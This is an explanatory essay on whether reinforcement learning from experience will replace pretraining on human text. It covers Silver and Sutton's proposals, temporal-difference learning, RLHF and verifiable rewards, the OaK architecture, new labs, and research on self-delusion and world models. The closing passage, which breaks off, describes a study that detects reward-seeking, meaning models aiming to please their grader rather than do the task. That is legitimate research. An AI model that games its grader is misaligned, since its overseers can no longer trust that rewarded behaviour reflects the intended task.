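# Will learning from experience replace learning from human text?

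## How does learning from reward differ from learning to predict text?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start by learning to predict text that people have written. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI's future lies in agents that learn mainly from experience, meaning the data an agent produces by acting in an environment and observing the results. (Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.) In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the opposing case to Sutton that imitating people gives a model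 a good prior, a set of sensible approaches to start from, and that learning from experience can build on it.

People in this dispute often make three claims together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that experience will become the main source of training data. The second is that AI can do without any human data, meaning the text, demonstrations, labels and preferences that people produce. The third and boldest is that starting from human data does harm.

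### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives out a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Pretraining, the long first phase of training on a huge and mostly human-written body of text, compares these numbers with the token that the text really has in that place. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

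$$L = -\log p(\text{true next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and 2.53 if it is "that". An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true token more probable. The same thing happens at every position in the text, and C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, has 156 billion tokens.

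In pretraining, an error is a low probability on the word that a person wrote. The loss doesn't measure whether the sentence is true or whether acting on it would work. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2" and can learn to assume that professors are men from enough sentences that begin "The professor said that he". The loss treats both examples alike. The model's guesses also have no consequences during pretraining. At each position, the procedure discards the guess and supplies the original text up to that point (engineers call this teacher forcing), so a model that would have written something foolish gets no data on what would have followed.

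A model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. A prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights, and Jurafsky and Martin call any improvement that happens this way in-context learning. The weights stay fixed partly because the text-prediction loss requires a text that already contains the right continuation, and when a model is answering a question, it has only the tokens it has just produced. Developers can collect conversations and train on them later, but that produces a new version of the model rather than one that learns as it goes. Changing a network's weights continually also causes other problems.

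### Acting for reward

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, describes an agent and the world as exchanging three signals. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is possibly incomplete information about the world, and a reward, which is a single number. It sends back an action, which may affect what it observes next. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent's stream is the unbroken sequence of these signals over its lifetime.

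A reward scores the action the agent took without showing which action would have been best, whereas next-token prediction provides the correct token every time. So an agent that learns from reward has to try different actions, including some that look worse than the one it currently rates highest, and accept some poor results to find out which work best.

In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton includes prediction as well as reward in learning from experience, provided that the agent predicts its own data stream. He excludes supervised learning, which relies on specially prepared training data. He told Patel that he objects to next-token prediction because the next token is what the model ought to say, not what the world will do in response.

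Sutton's own design for an agent has four parts. Perception turns the history of observations and actions into a compact summary of the present situation, the state. For a program that plays Atari video games the state may be no more than the last four frames and the latest action; for a chess player, perception is the step from pieces on squares to threats and pawn structure. The policy is the rule that picks an action in a given state, and it has to be fast. The value function turns the state into a number, the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. The world model predicts which state will follow if the agent takes a certain action. (Sutton prefers the term "transition model", because perception already contains much of what the agent knows about the world.)

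An agent with a value function and a world model can plan. It uses the world model to predict the results of actions it has not taken, rates those results with the value function, and shifts its policy towards the actions with better results. Reward is only a small part of what the agent learns from. The world model learns from everything the agent senses, which is Sutton's answer to the worry that one number per step is too little information to learn much from. He also concedes that few agents have all four parts in developed form.

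That leaves the problem of delay. A chess game may last sixty moves, and the reward comes at the end, so how does it improve move twenty? The standard answer is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton explained to Patel with a captured piece. The value function predicts the outcome of the game. When the agent takes a piece, the prediction goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton and Barto, in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook, give the simplest form of the update to the value function:

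$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

Here $V(S_t)$ is the estimated value of the state at time $t$, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step later, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one made a step later that uses this reward.

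Suppose there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a win gives a reward of 1, so the value is the estimated chance of winning. The estimate is 0.50 before the capture and 0.70 after the capture and the opponent's reply. The game is still going on, so the reward is 0 and the error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The same positive error can also be used to make the policy more likely to choose the capture. The agent didn't need to be told that captures are good, because the 0.70 came from earlier games in which similar positions tended to end in wins. The estimates are compared with a real result only on the last move of a game, when the reward arrives.

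An agent could also wait for the result and then correct all its predictions, but that is slower. Sutton and Barto describe a driver who leaves the highway expecting another 15 minutes on the road. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects ten more. The trip from the exit takes 23 minutes in total. A learner that waits until arrival finds an error of eight minutes. A temporal-difference learner finds an error of 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes while it is still behind the truck, and starts correcting there. Learning along the way matters much more for a start-up that may pay off in ten years, which is Patel's example.

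### Rewards for language models

Today's chatbots learn in both ways. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues texts but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable prediction of what might come next on a web page, but it doesn't answer the request. Developers therefore follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which uses the same next-token loss on a collection of instructions and good responses, and then train the model with reward.

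In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt and annotators pick the one they like better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula puts the probability that people prefer the first at $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. One prompt in Jurafsky and Martin asks whether garlic helps with colds, and the preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink. Annotators chose that answer without testing whether garlic works. The model now learns from its own output, which it never did in pretraining, but its reward is a prediction of human opinion, whereas a grounded reward would measure the effects of the model's action.

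A verifiable reward replaces the annotator with an automatic check: the final number in a maths answer is correct, the program passes its unit tests, the proof checker accepts the proof. The model writes a batch of answers to a problem, each answer gets a 1 or a 0, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Zhang, in *Introduction to Foundation Model Posttraining*, lecture slides from 2026, notes that recent reasoning models need reinforcement learning of this further kind on top of the usual stages. The algorithms are the same ones that serve for preferences, the policy-gradient methods that Nathan Lambert covers in *Core training methods*, a part of his textbook for Manning. In the simplest version the change in the weights $\theta$ is

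$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, here the language model itself, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of the batch. If two answers out of eight pass the check, $b$ is 0.25, so each passing answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25.

This is close to pretraining, which also follows the gradient of a log-probability. But here the model wrote the text instead of a person, and the factor multiplying the gradient can be negative, so the model also learns from failures. By the definition above, this is a narrow kind of learning from experience. The environment consists of a problem and a checker, each episode ends with the answer, and the developers freeze the weights again before release. The method also requires a pretrained model that already gets some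 answers right.

### Two options

In a hypothetical case, experts who repeatedly face the same kind of problem choose option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, although A succeeds 50% of the time and B succeeds 90% of the time. They may prefer A just because their teachers used it.

A network that learns to predict the experts' choices reaches its lowest loss when its probabilities match theirs, 80% for A and 20% for B. More data only brings it closer to that mixture. If it chooses according to those probabilities, it succeeds 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58), as often as the experts do. If it always chooses the most probable option, A, it succeeds only 50% of the time. A reward learner that has tried both options often enough to learn which succeeds more often chooses B and succeeds 90% of the time.

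An imitator can improve too, though, if the records include outcomes. In the example, 40 of the 100 cases are successes with A and 18 are successes with B. A network that imitates only those 58 will choose B 31% of the time and succeed in 62% of cases. Lambert's *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling* lists a related method, rejection sampling, as a standard part of the training pipeline, in which the model produces many answers and the trainer keeps the good ones as new training data. Repeating the filter on the model's own choices raises the success rate further. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 5/9, and after ten rounds the success rate is just under 90%. But from the second round on, the successes in the data are the model's own, so this is already a slow way of learning from experience.

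Anyone can tell from the experts' records alone that B is better, by tallying how often each option worked. But if an option C works 95% of the time and no expert ever chose it, somebody has to try it to find that out.

The figure of 90% leaves out the successes lost while the learner is still trying both options. Each try of A instead of B loses 0.4 of a success on average, so a learner that tries each option twenty times gets about eight fewer successes than one that chose B from the start. That loss hardly matters in a computer game, but it may be a reason not to run a trial of medical treatments. The example also favours the reward learner because choosing between A and B by coin toss would succeed 70% of the time, which is already more often than the experts do. In most tasks worth learning, random behaviour does far worse than people do, and where it almost never succeeds, a learner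 that starts from nothing may find no reward to learn from.

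## What do experience-first researchers propose to build?

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton divided the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement-learning programs mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and other games, where a simulator provides endless practice and the rules determine who wins. The same methods didn't carry over to open-ended problems, in which success is harder to define. In the era of human data, researchers switched to language models, which can do far more kinds of things because they learn from human writing on so many subjects. Silver and Sutton think that in the switch the field lost the power of discovery shown by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play both games. The era of experience would combine that power with the breadth of language models.

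Experience-first researchers' case for learning from experience is mostly about training data. They expect developers to use up the human text that can still improve a strong model, and that text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved. Artificial data generated by a fixed method doesn't help for long either, because an improving model soon outgrows it. An agent's own experience can stay useful as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a worse one never saw. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

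The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Its authors believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation for it.

### A health assistant that learns from results

Experience-first researchers propose four changes: a continuous stream of experience in place of separate conversations, actions and observations in the world, grounded rewards, and planning based on consequences. One of Silver and Sutton's examples, a health assistant, would differ from a chatbot in all four ways.

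Experience-first researchers propose a health assistant that would follow the same person for months or years through wearable devices that record sleep and activity. It could learn that an exercise programme which leaves this user tired for two weeks improves their sleep by the third month. A chatbot that gives advice about poor sleep usually doesn't learn how it turned out, because it carries little or nothing into the next conversation.

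A chatbot acts by writing text to a person and observes what the person types back. Silver and Sutton want agents to operate computers through the screen and keyboard, run code, read sensors, and steer a telescope or a laboratory robot. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already shown prototypes that operate a computer the way a person does.) The health assistant would see heart-rate readings that the user never mentions and might book a gym session as well as suggest one.

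The agent's reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. The usual alternative is to have people rate advice before anyone tries it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If an expert underrates a treatment that works, an agent trained on those ratings learns to avoid it. People can still provide grounded reward if they report after the event, for example on how tired they feel after exercising or whether a cake tasted good. The user could also adjust how the reward combines these signals.

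To choose between recommending a local gym and a health podcast, the assistant would use a world model to predict how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then compare its prediction with what happened and correct the model. Current language models reason in chains of humanlike text, but Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They also worry that an agent trained on human reasoning would inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, which people moved beyond by running experiments and observing the results. They still suggest that a language model could propose actions or simulate consequences inside the planning process.

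The example also shows how slowly this kind of experience can arrive. If a change in routine takes two weeks to affect someone's resting heart rate, one user provides about 26 trials a year, and illness, holidays and stress at work obscure the results of many of them. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because a computer checks a proof quickly. A health assistant would have to pool results from a great many users or start out knowing a lot about health. Silver and Sutton mention the slowness of physical experience as a possible safety benefit, because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. Their science agent avoids the delay by measuring the strength of new materials in a simulator, which brings back some of the limits of the era of simulation.

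### The Alberta Plan and OaK

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* says little about what goes on inside the agent. Sutton has been more specific in the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme that he set out in 2022 and discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with him and his former student Javed. He considers step two almost the most important. In continual deep learning, as this step is called, a deep network keeps learning from its stream of experience without losing what it already knows. An agent that could do this could also keep its world model up to date. The second half of the plan is about abstractions, the larger units in which an agent thinks.

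An agent needs these abstractions because it acts in tiny steps but has to plan in large ones. A person doesn't plan a flight to another city as a sequence of muscle movements, for example. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who discover very specific movements through practice and often have private names for them, or no names at all. Sutton thinks designers can't supply the right abstractions in advance because they depend on the world the agent finds itself in. In a lecture reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he argued that an agent must be able to grow more complex while it runs.

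His design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". The knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. A talk announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, gives the five steps by which it creates them. A hypothetical household robot that fetches cups could go through them like this:

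1. It creates a new feature, a signal computed from its sensors. This one happens to switch on when the kitchen door is open, although nobody has told the robot about doors.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the feature switch on.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. By trial and error it finds a way to turn the handle and push, and it stops when the door is open.
4. It learns a model of the option: how long opening the door takes, how much battery it uses, and where the robot ends up.
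5. It plans with the model, treating "open the kitchen door" as a single move.

The cycle then repeats, and new features can build on old ones. Once the robot can open the door, it can learn an option for fetching a cup from the kitchen.

Planning with options works much like the temporal-difference update, except that the agent looks ahead by a whole option instead of one time step. In the standard theory, the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ is

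$$Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')$$

where $r(s,o)$ is the reward the agent expects to collect while the option runs, $p(s' \mid s,o)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$ (scaled down for the time it takes, if later rewards count for less), and $V(s')$ is the value of that state. Suppose that holding a cup is worth 10 to the robot and failing to get one is worth 2, with no discounting. Going to the kitchen costs 3 units of battery and succeeds 90% of the time, so it is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. Looking on the living-room table costs 1 unit and succeeds half the time, which makes it worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The robot should go to the kitchen.

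Options also make the search much smaller. If the robot has four basic movements and the trip takes 40 of them, there are 4⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴. If it has five options and needs three in a row, there are 125. But this helps only if the options are good. A feature that detects a particular pattern of shadows would also give the robot a subproblem, an option and a model, all of which would waste its time. Sutton's answer is generate and test, in which the agent proposes many new features and keeps those that turn out to be useful. How well that would work in an environment as complex as a real home is probably the largest open question about OaK.

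The separate step sizes are meant to protect old knowledge. Each one acts as the $\alpha$ in the temporal-difference update. If two weights both receive a gradient of 2, the one with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2 and the one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. Sutton wants most weights to have tiny step sizes so that a new example changes the network in only a few places. The agent must also learn the step sizes, through "online cross-validation". Roughly, a weight's step size should grow if its recent changes have helped with the examples that came next, and shrink if they have hurt. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, contrast this kind of learning with Adam and RMSProp, two common training algorithms that adapt step sizes by a rule of thumb.

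Sutton says he has "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out all the steps, which seems a fair description of where OaK stands. He overstated the gap in the field when he told Sequoia's interviewers that nobody has yet learned a world model and then planned with it. His own paper with Silver cites MuZero, which mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Javed immediately narrowed the statement to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself, and this is the gap OaK is supposed to fill.

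### The superlearner

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build what he calls a superlearner. According to the company's description in a joint press release (Google Cloud, 2026), the superlearner would discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, "without relying on human data". Ineffable expects it to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology before going beyond them.

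Language is the strangest item on that list, because an agent on its own has nobody to talk to. Presumably it would take a population of agents to invent a language, and it wouldn't be English. To tell people about its discoveries, the superlearner would still have to learn a human language from people. Whether that counts as relying on human data depends on the definition. Silver and Sutton noted in 2025 that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

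The superlearner also needs an environment to learn in. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin are partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that co-led Ineffable's first funding round. Their *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it". If that means a simulated world, Sutton and Javed have already objected that any world people can program is tiny compared with the real one. When Huang pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it against real roads. He thinks agents should learn from simulators they make themselves, because an agent can correct its own world model as it goes. Even without human text, a built world may contain a lot of human knowledge, because somebody has to decide what is in it.

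### The two companies

Ineffable has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever. In June it chose Google as its preferred cloud provider, with plans for a very large cluster of Nvidia chips. According to the press release, agents that generate their own data need enormous computing power because they must act, evaluate the results and learn all at once. Four of the six cofounders who joined later in the year had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, leads the reinforcement-learning work and has used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms.

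Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters (a network's weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The lab says on its website that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The main motivation is the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance.

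Javed concedes that 20 watts is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than that. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today. The same rate gives only a tenfold improvement in five years, so the early end of Javed's range depends much more on better algorithms. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, and says this is why large AI companies with products to sell won't pursue them.

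By December 2026, neither company had publicly shown a working agent of the kind it describes. Ineffable's funding reflects what investors believe about Silver and is very weak evidence about whether a superlearner is possible.

Sutton also seems to have become less satisfied with the available tools. In 2025 he and Silver considered today's technology a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. When he announced Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

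### How strong is the claim?

These researchers all expect experience to become the main source of training data. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that it would "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". It already had for AlphaProof, which learned from a thousand proofs generated through experience for every human proof.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" leaves a role for human data. It praises AlphaProof, which started from 100,000 proofs written by people, and proposes that "a small amount of human data" could guide a large amount of autonomous learning. Silver's company, Ineffable, went well beyond this in 2026 by claiming that human data is unnecessary. Its investors put the claim most bluntly: "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver may have believed this all along and left it out of a paper he wrote with a co-author.

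Oak Lab's position is milder. Javed told Sequoia's interviewers that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as the model goes on learning afterwards, although The Decoder reports that an OaK agent is supposed to start with no specific knowledge of its world. Javed doesn't think anyone could simply switch on continual learning in an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. Developers would have to train a new model with the new algorithms, but his argument doesn't rule out training it on human text. Sutton expects that makers of future robots will copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy keep learning, so the copy's initial knowledge would come from another agent's experience.

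It is harder to find anyone who says outright that starting from human data does harm. Silver and Sutton describe a ceiling on performance, but they attribute it to imitation "in isolation" and to rewards that depend on human prejudgement. They think an agent can inherit human errors, but that contact with the world can correct them. In the podcast, Sutton mostly complains about researchers. He says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people attached to existing knowledge have neglected learning.

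Huang and Lin come closest to claiming that human data does harm. They write that a system trained on human data "may" have fundamental limitations, and point to AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that used no human games. By their figures, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A proper test would train the same agent with and without human data, give both versions equal experience, and check whether the one given human data ended up worse. The Elo figures are weaker evidence than that, because Silver's team also changed the network and the search, and because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play it millions of times.

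## Do models trained on human text lack goals and ground truth?

Sutton also has a more basic objection to starting from a language model, and it doesn't depend on Elo ratings or any other measure of performance. He told Patel that a model trained to predict text has no goal, so nothing it outputs is right or wrong and nothing it has learned counts as knowledge. His argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
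2. Predicting tokens doesn't change the world, so it isn't a goal.
3. Without a goal, no output is right or wrong, so there is no ground truth, meaning no fact to check an output against.
4. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so a system without ground truth can't have any.
5. A model of what people would say isn't a model of what will happen.

If all these claims are correct, a language model gives an agent no head start in learning from experience. The claim about world models holds up better than the others, though not completely.

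### Goals

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The definition doesn't require the goals to be the system's own, just as an accountant is no less intelligent for pursuing a client's goals. It also leaves open what a goal is. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually treat a goal as a reward to maximise, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the idea that this covers all goals as one of the field's dogmas. It still seems reasonable to accept the definition, because most of the dispute is about whether language models meet it.

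Patel said that models trained on human text do have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton replied that a model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. He is right about pretraining, where the next token always comes from the training text. But when a model is in use, its output can change the world, for example when a computer runs a command the model wrote.

Something can have effects without having a goal, as a falling rock does. But a model trained to imitate people can reproduce behaviour that serves a goal. If it predicts a strong chess player's moves accurately enough, it will play moves that tend to win, even though its loss doesn't measure winning. To test how well this generalises, one could check whether the model still finds good moves in positions unlike any in its training data.

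The claim that these models lack goals is much weaker for models that developers have also trained with reward. When Patel brought up the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He objected only that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. This is a large concession because developers train most deployed chatbots on human preferences, automatic checks or both. The objection applies mainly to models that have only been pretrained, which few people use directly.

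### Ground truth and prior knowledge

On Sutton's own account of learning, the lack of a goal does not imply the lack of ground truth. An agent can correct its world model without any reward, so a prediction can be right or wrong without a goal. In next-token prediction, each prediction can be checked against the token that actually comes next.

Sutton objects that the next word in a text shows a model only what it ought to say. But a lot of text records what happened. Programming tutorials often show the output a program produced, and laboratory notebooks list the results of experiments. To predict the word after "the litmus paper turned", a model has to predict the result of the test, provided the writer recorded it correctly. If every text on a subject repeated the same subtle error, pretraining would not expose it. Text therefore provides a ground truth about what people wrote, which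 is a useful but imperfect guide to what happened.

Sutton also argues that a system only predicts something if it changes when the prediction turns out wrong. Patel pointed out that a model can say how a user will probably respond, and that a model working on a maths problem sometimes notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton didn't accept either example, because an unexpected response doesn't lead the model to adjust. This objection would apply to any system with fixed weights, including a trained AlphaZero, which learned entirely from experience but doesn't update its weights during a match when its opponent makes a surprising move.

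Sutton told Patel that people can give a reinforcement learning agent prior knowledge, because the reward allows the agent to check it. Pretraining followed by reward training fits that description quite well. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, and the answer is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random output would match the answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. Pretraining has given the model a first guess at what will pass the check, and reward training can then raise its success rate. Whether such a prior helps in the long run is an empirical question.

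So reward training answers the objections about goals, right answers and prior knowledge, at least on the tasks it covers. It doesn't necessarily answer the objection about world models, because a model could learn to satisfy a checker without learning much about what its actions do elsewhere.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Patel called language models the best world models anyone has built. Sutton replied that language models don't have world models but mimic people who do. Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous, with researchers using it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Sutton uses it to mean a model that predicts what will follow an action.

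The best formal version of his worry predates the interview by several years. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model then learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records, opening a box always leads to a prize.

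The model predicts the expert perfectly. But when it plays the game itself, without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize. The real chance is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, which made sense only when an informed expert was choosing. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

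In a game with a single choice, the mistake costs nothing, because both boxes are equally good bets. It becomes expensive when the model has to learn from several tries. Ortega and colleagues also consider a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is a little careless, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model starts with a probability of 20% that any given machine is best. Write $\theta$ for the best machine, $a$ for the machine played and $o$ for the result. If the model treats its own play like the expert's, it updates by

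$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor on the right is the evidence from the choice itself. The correct update leaves it out:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causality and marks an action as an intervention, something the model did without knowing $\theta$. Suppose the model plays machine 3. The probability that machine 3 is best then becomes:

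| Result | Own play as evidence | Own play as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 82% | 43% |
| Loss | 33% | 8% |

With the wrong update, the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. The loss makes machine 3 three times less likely relative to each of the others, but the choice makes it six times more likely, so each loss doubles its odds against each of them. In one run of 20 plays by Ortega and colleagues, the deluded model played a bad machine 19 times and won only five times. It settled on a bad machine in two of its three runs, whereas the correct update led to the best machine in all three. The three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows from the algebra.

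A chatbot can go wrong in the same way. In an imagined conversation, a user asks what is on the menu and the AI invents cheeseburgers. The user says the menu has tacos, but the AI soon goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write about what is on a menu usually know what is on it. A model that has learned this from text may treat its own invented sentence as if an informed person had written it.

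A trained network still has to learn when to apply the right formula. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the network chooses an action and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the right choice would have been. Training makes the expert's choice more probable, but the network's own action stays in the history. Over many tasks, the network learns to infer the hidden fact from the results of its actions rather than from the actions themselves.

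Recorded demonstrations can't provide this training. If the learner picks box 1 where the recorded expert picked box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened with box 1. More records don't help, because those in which an expert picked box 1 probably come from games where the prize was in box 1. In 2021 the researchers considered learning from recordings alone an open problem, and thought it would need assumptions about the hidden facts.

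This result supports Sutton's distinction between predicting people and predicting the consequences of one's own actions. It also suggests that reward training should help, because the model then learns from the results of choices it made without the expert's information. But the delusion only arises if the expert had information that the model lacks. If the user's prompt contains the menu, there is little room for delusion. So the result identifies situations in which imitation is likely to go wrong, but it doesn't show that text-trained models generally fail to understand consequences.

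### What competence requires

Sutton infers from the way language models are trained that they lack a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its training or architecture. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, which is close to Sutton's meaning.

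The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, after committing to one of two results: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely result. If it picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7 onwards, a push opens the door about 70% of the time. Anyone who can give the agent enough of these goals can recover the probabilities from its choices alone.

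The theorem requires several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe the state completely.
- The probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, where $n$ is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

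The error in the recovered probability is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.03 if it can handle 501. With two sub-goals it is 0.75, which is useless. An agent that pursues only immediate results may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't work out anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. The prize-or-frog game fits this pattern, because a deluded player does as well as possible when it chooses only once.

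The proof uses only a small subset of the goals, so the competence condition is less demanding than it sounds. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the condition. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

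The theorem implies that if an agent trained on human text can reliably complete many kinds of long tasks in an environment, it contains a model of that environment. Being trained on text therefore isn't enough to show that an agent lacks a world model. But the theorem doesn't establish that any existing language model has one, because nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions in the real world. The proof also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

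Like Sutton, Richens and colleagues expect that when an agent can't learn an accurate enough model in advance, it will have to learn some things as it goes, and only as fast as it can interact with the environment.

### What reward-trained models aim at

If reward training gives a language model a goal, it may not be the one its developers intended. A model that tries to do the task and a model that tries to please its grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership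 prefers double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy uses the marks it learned the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward.

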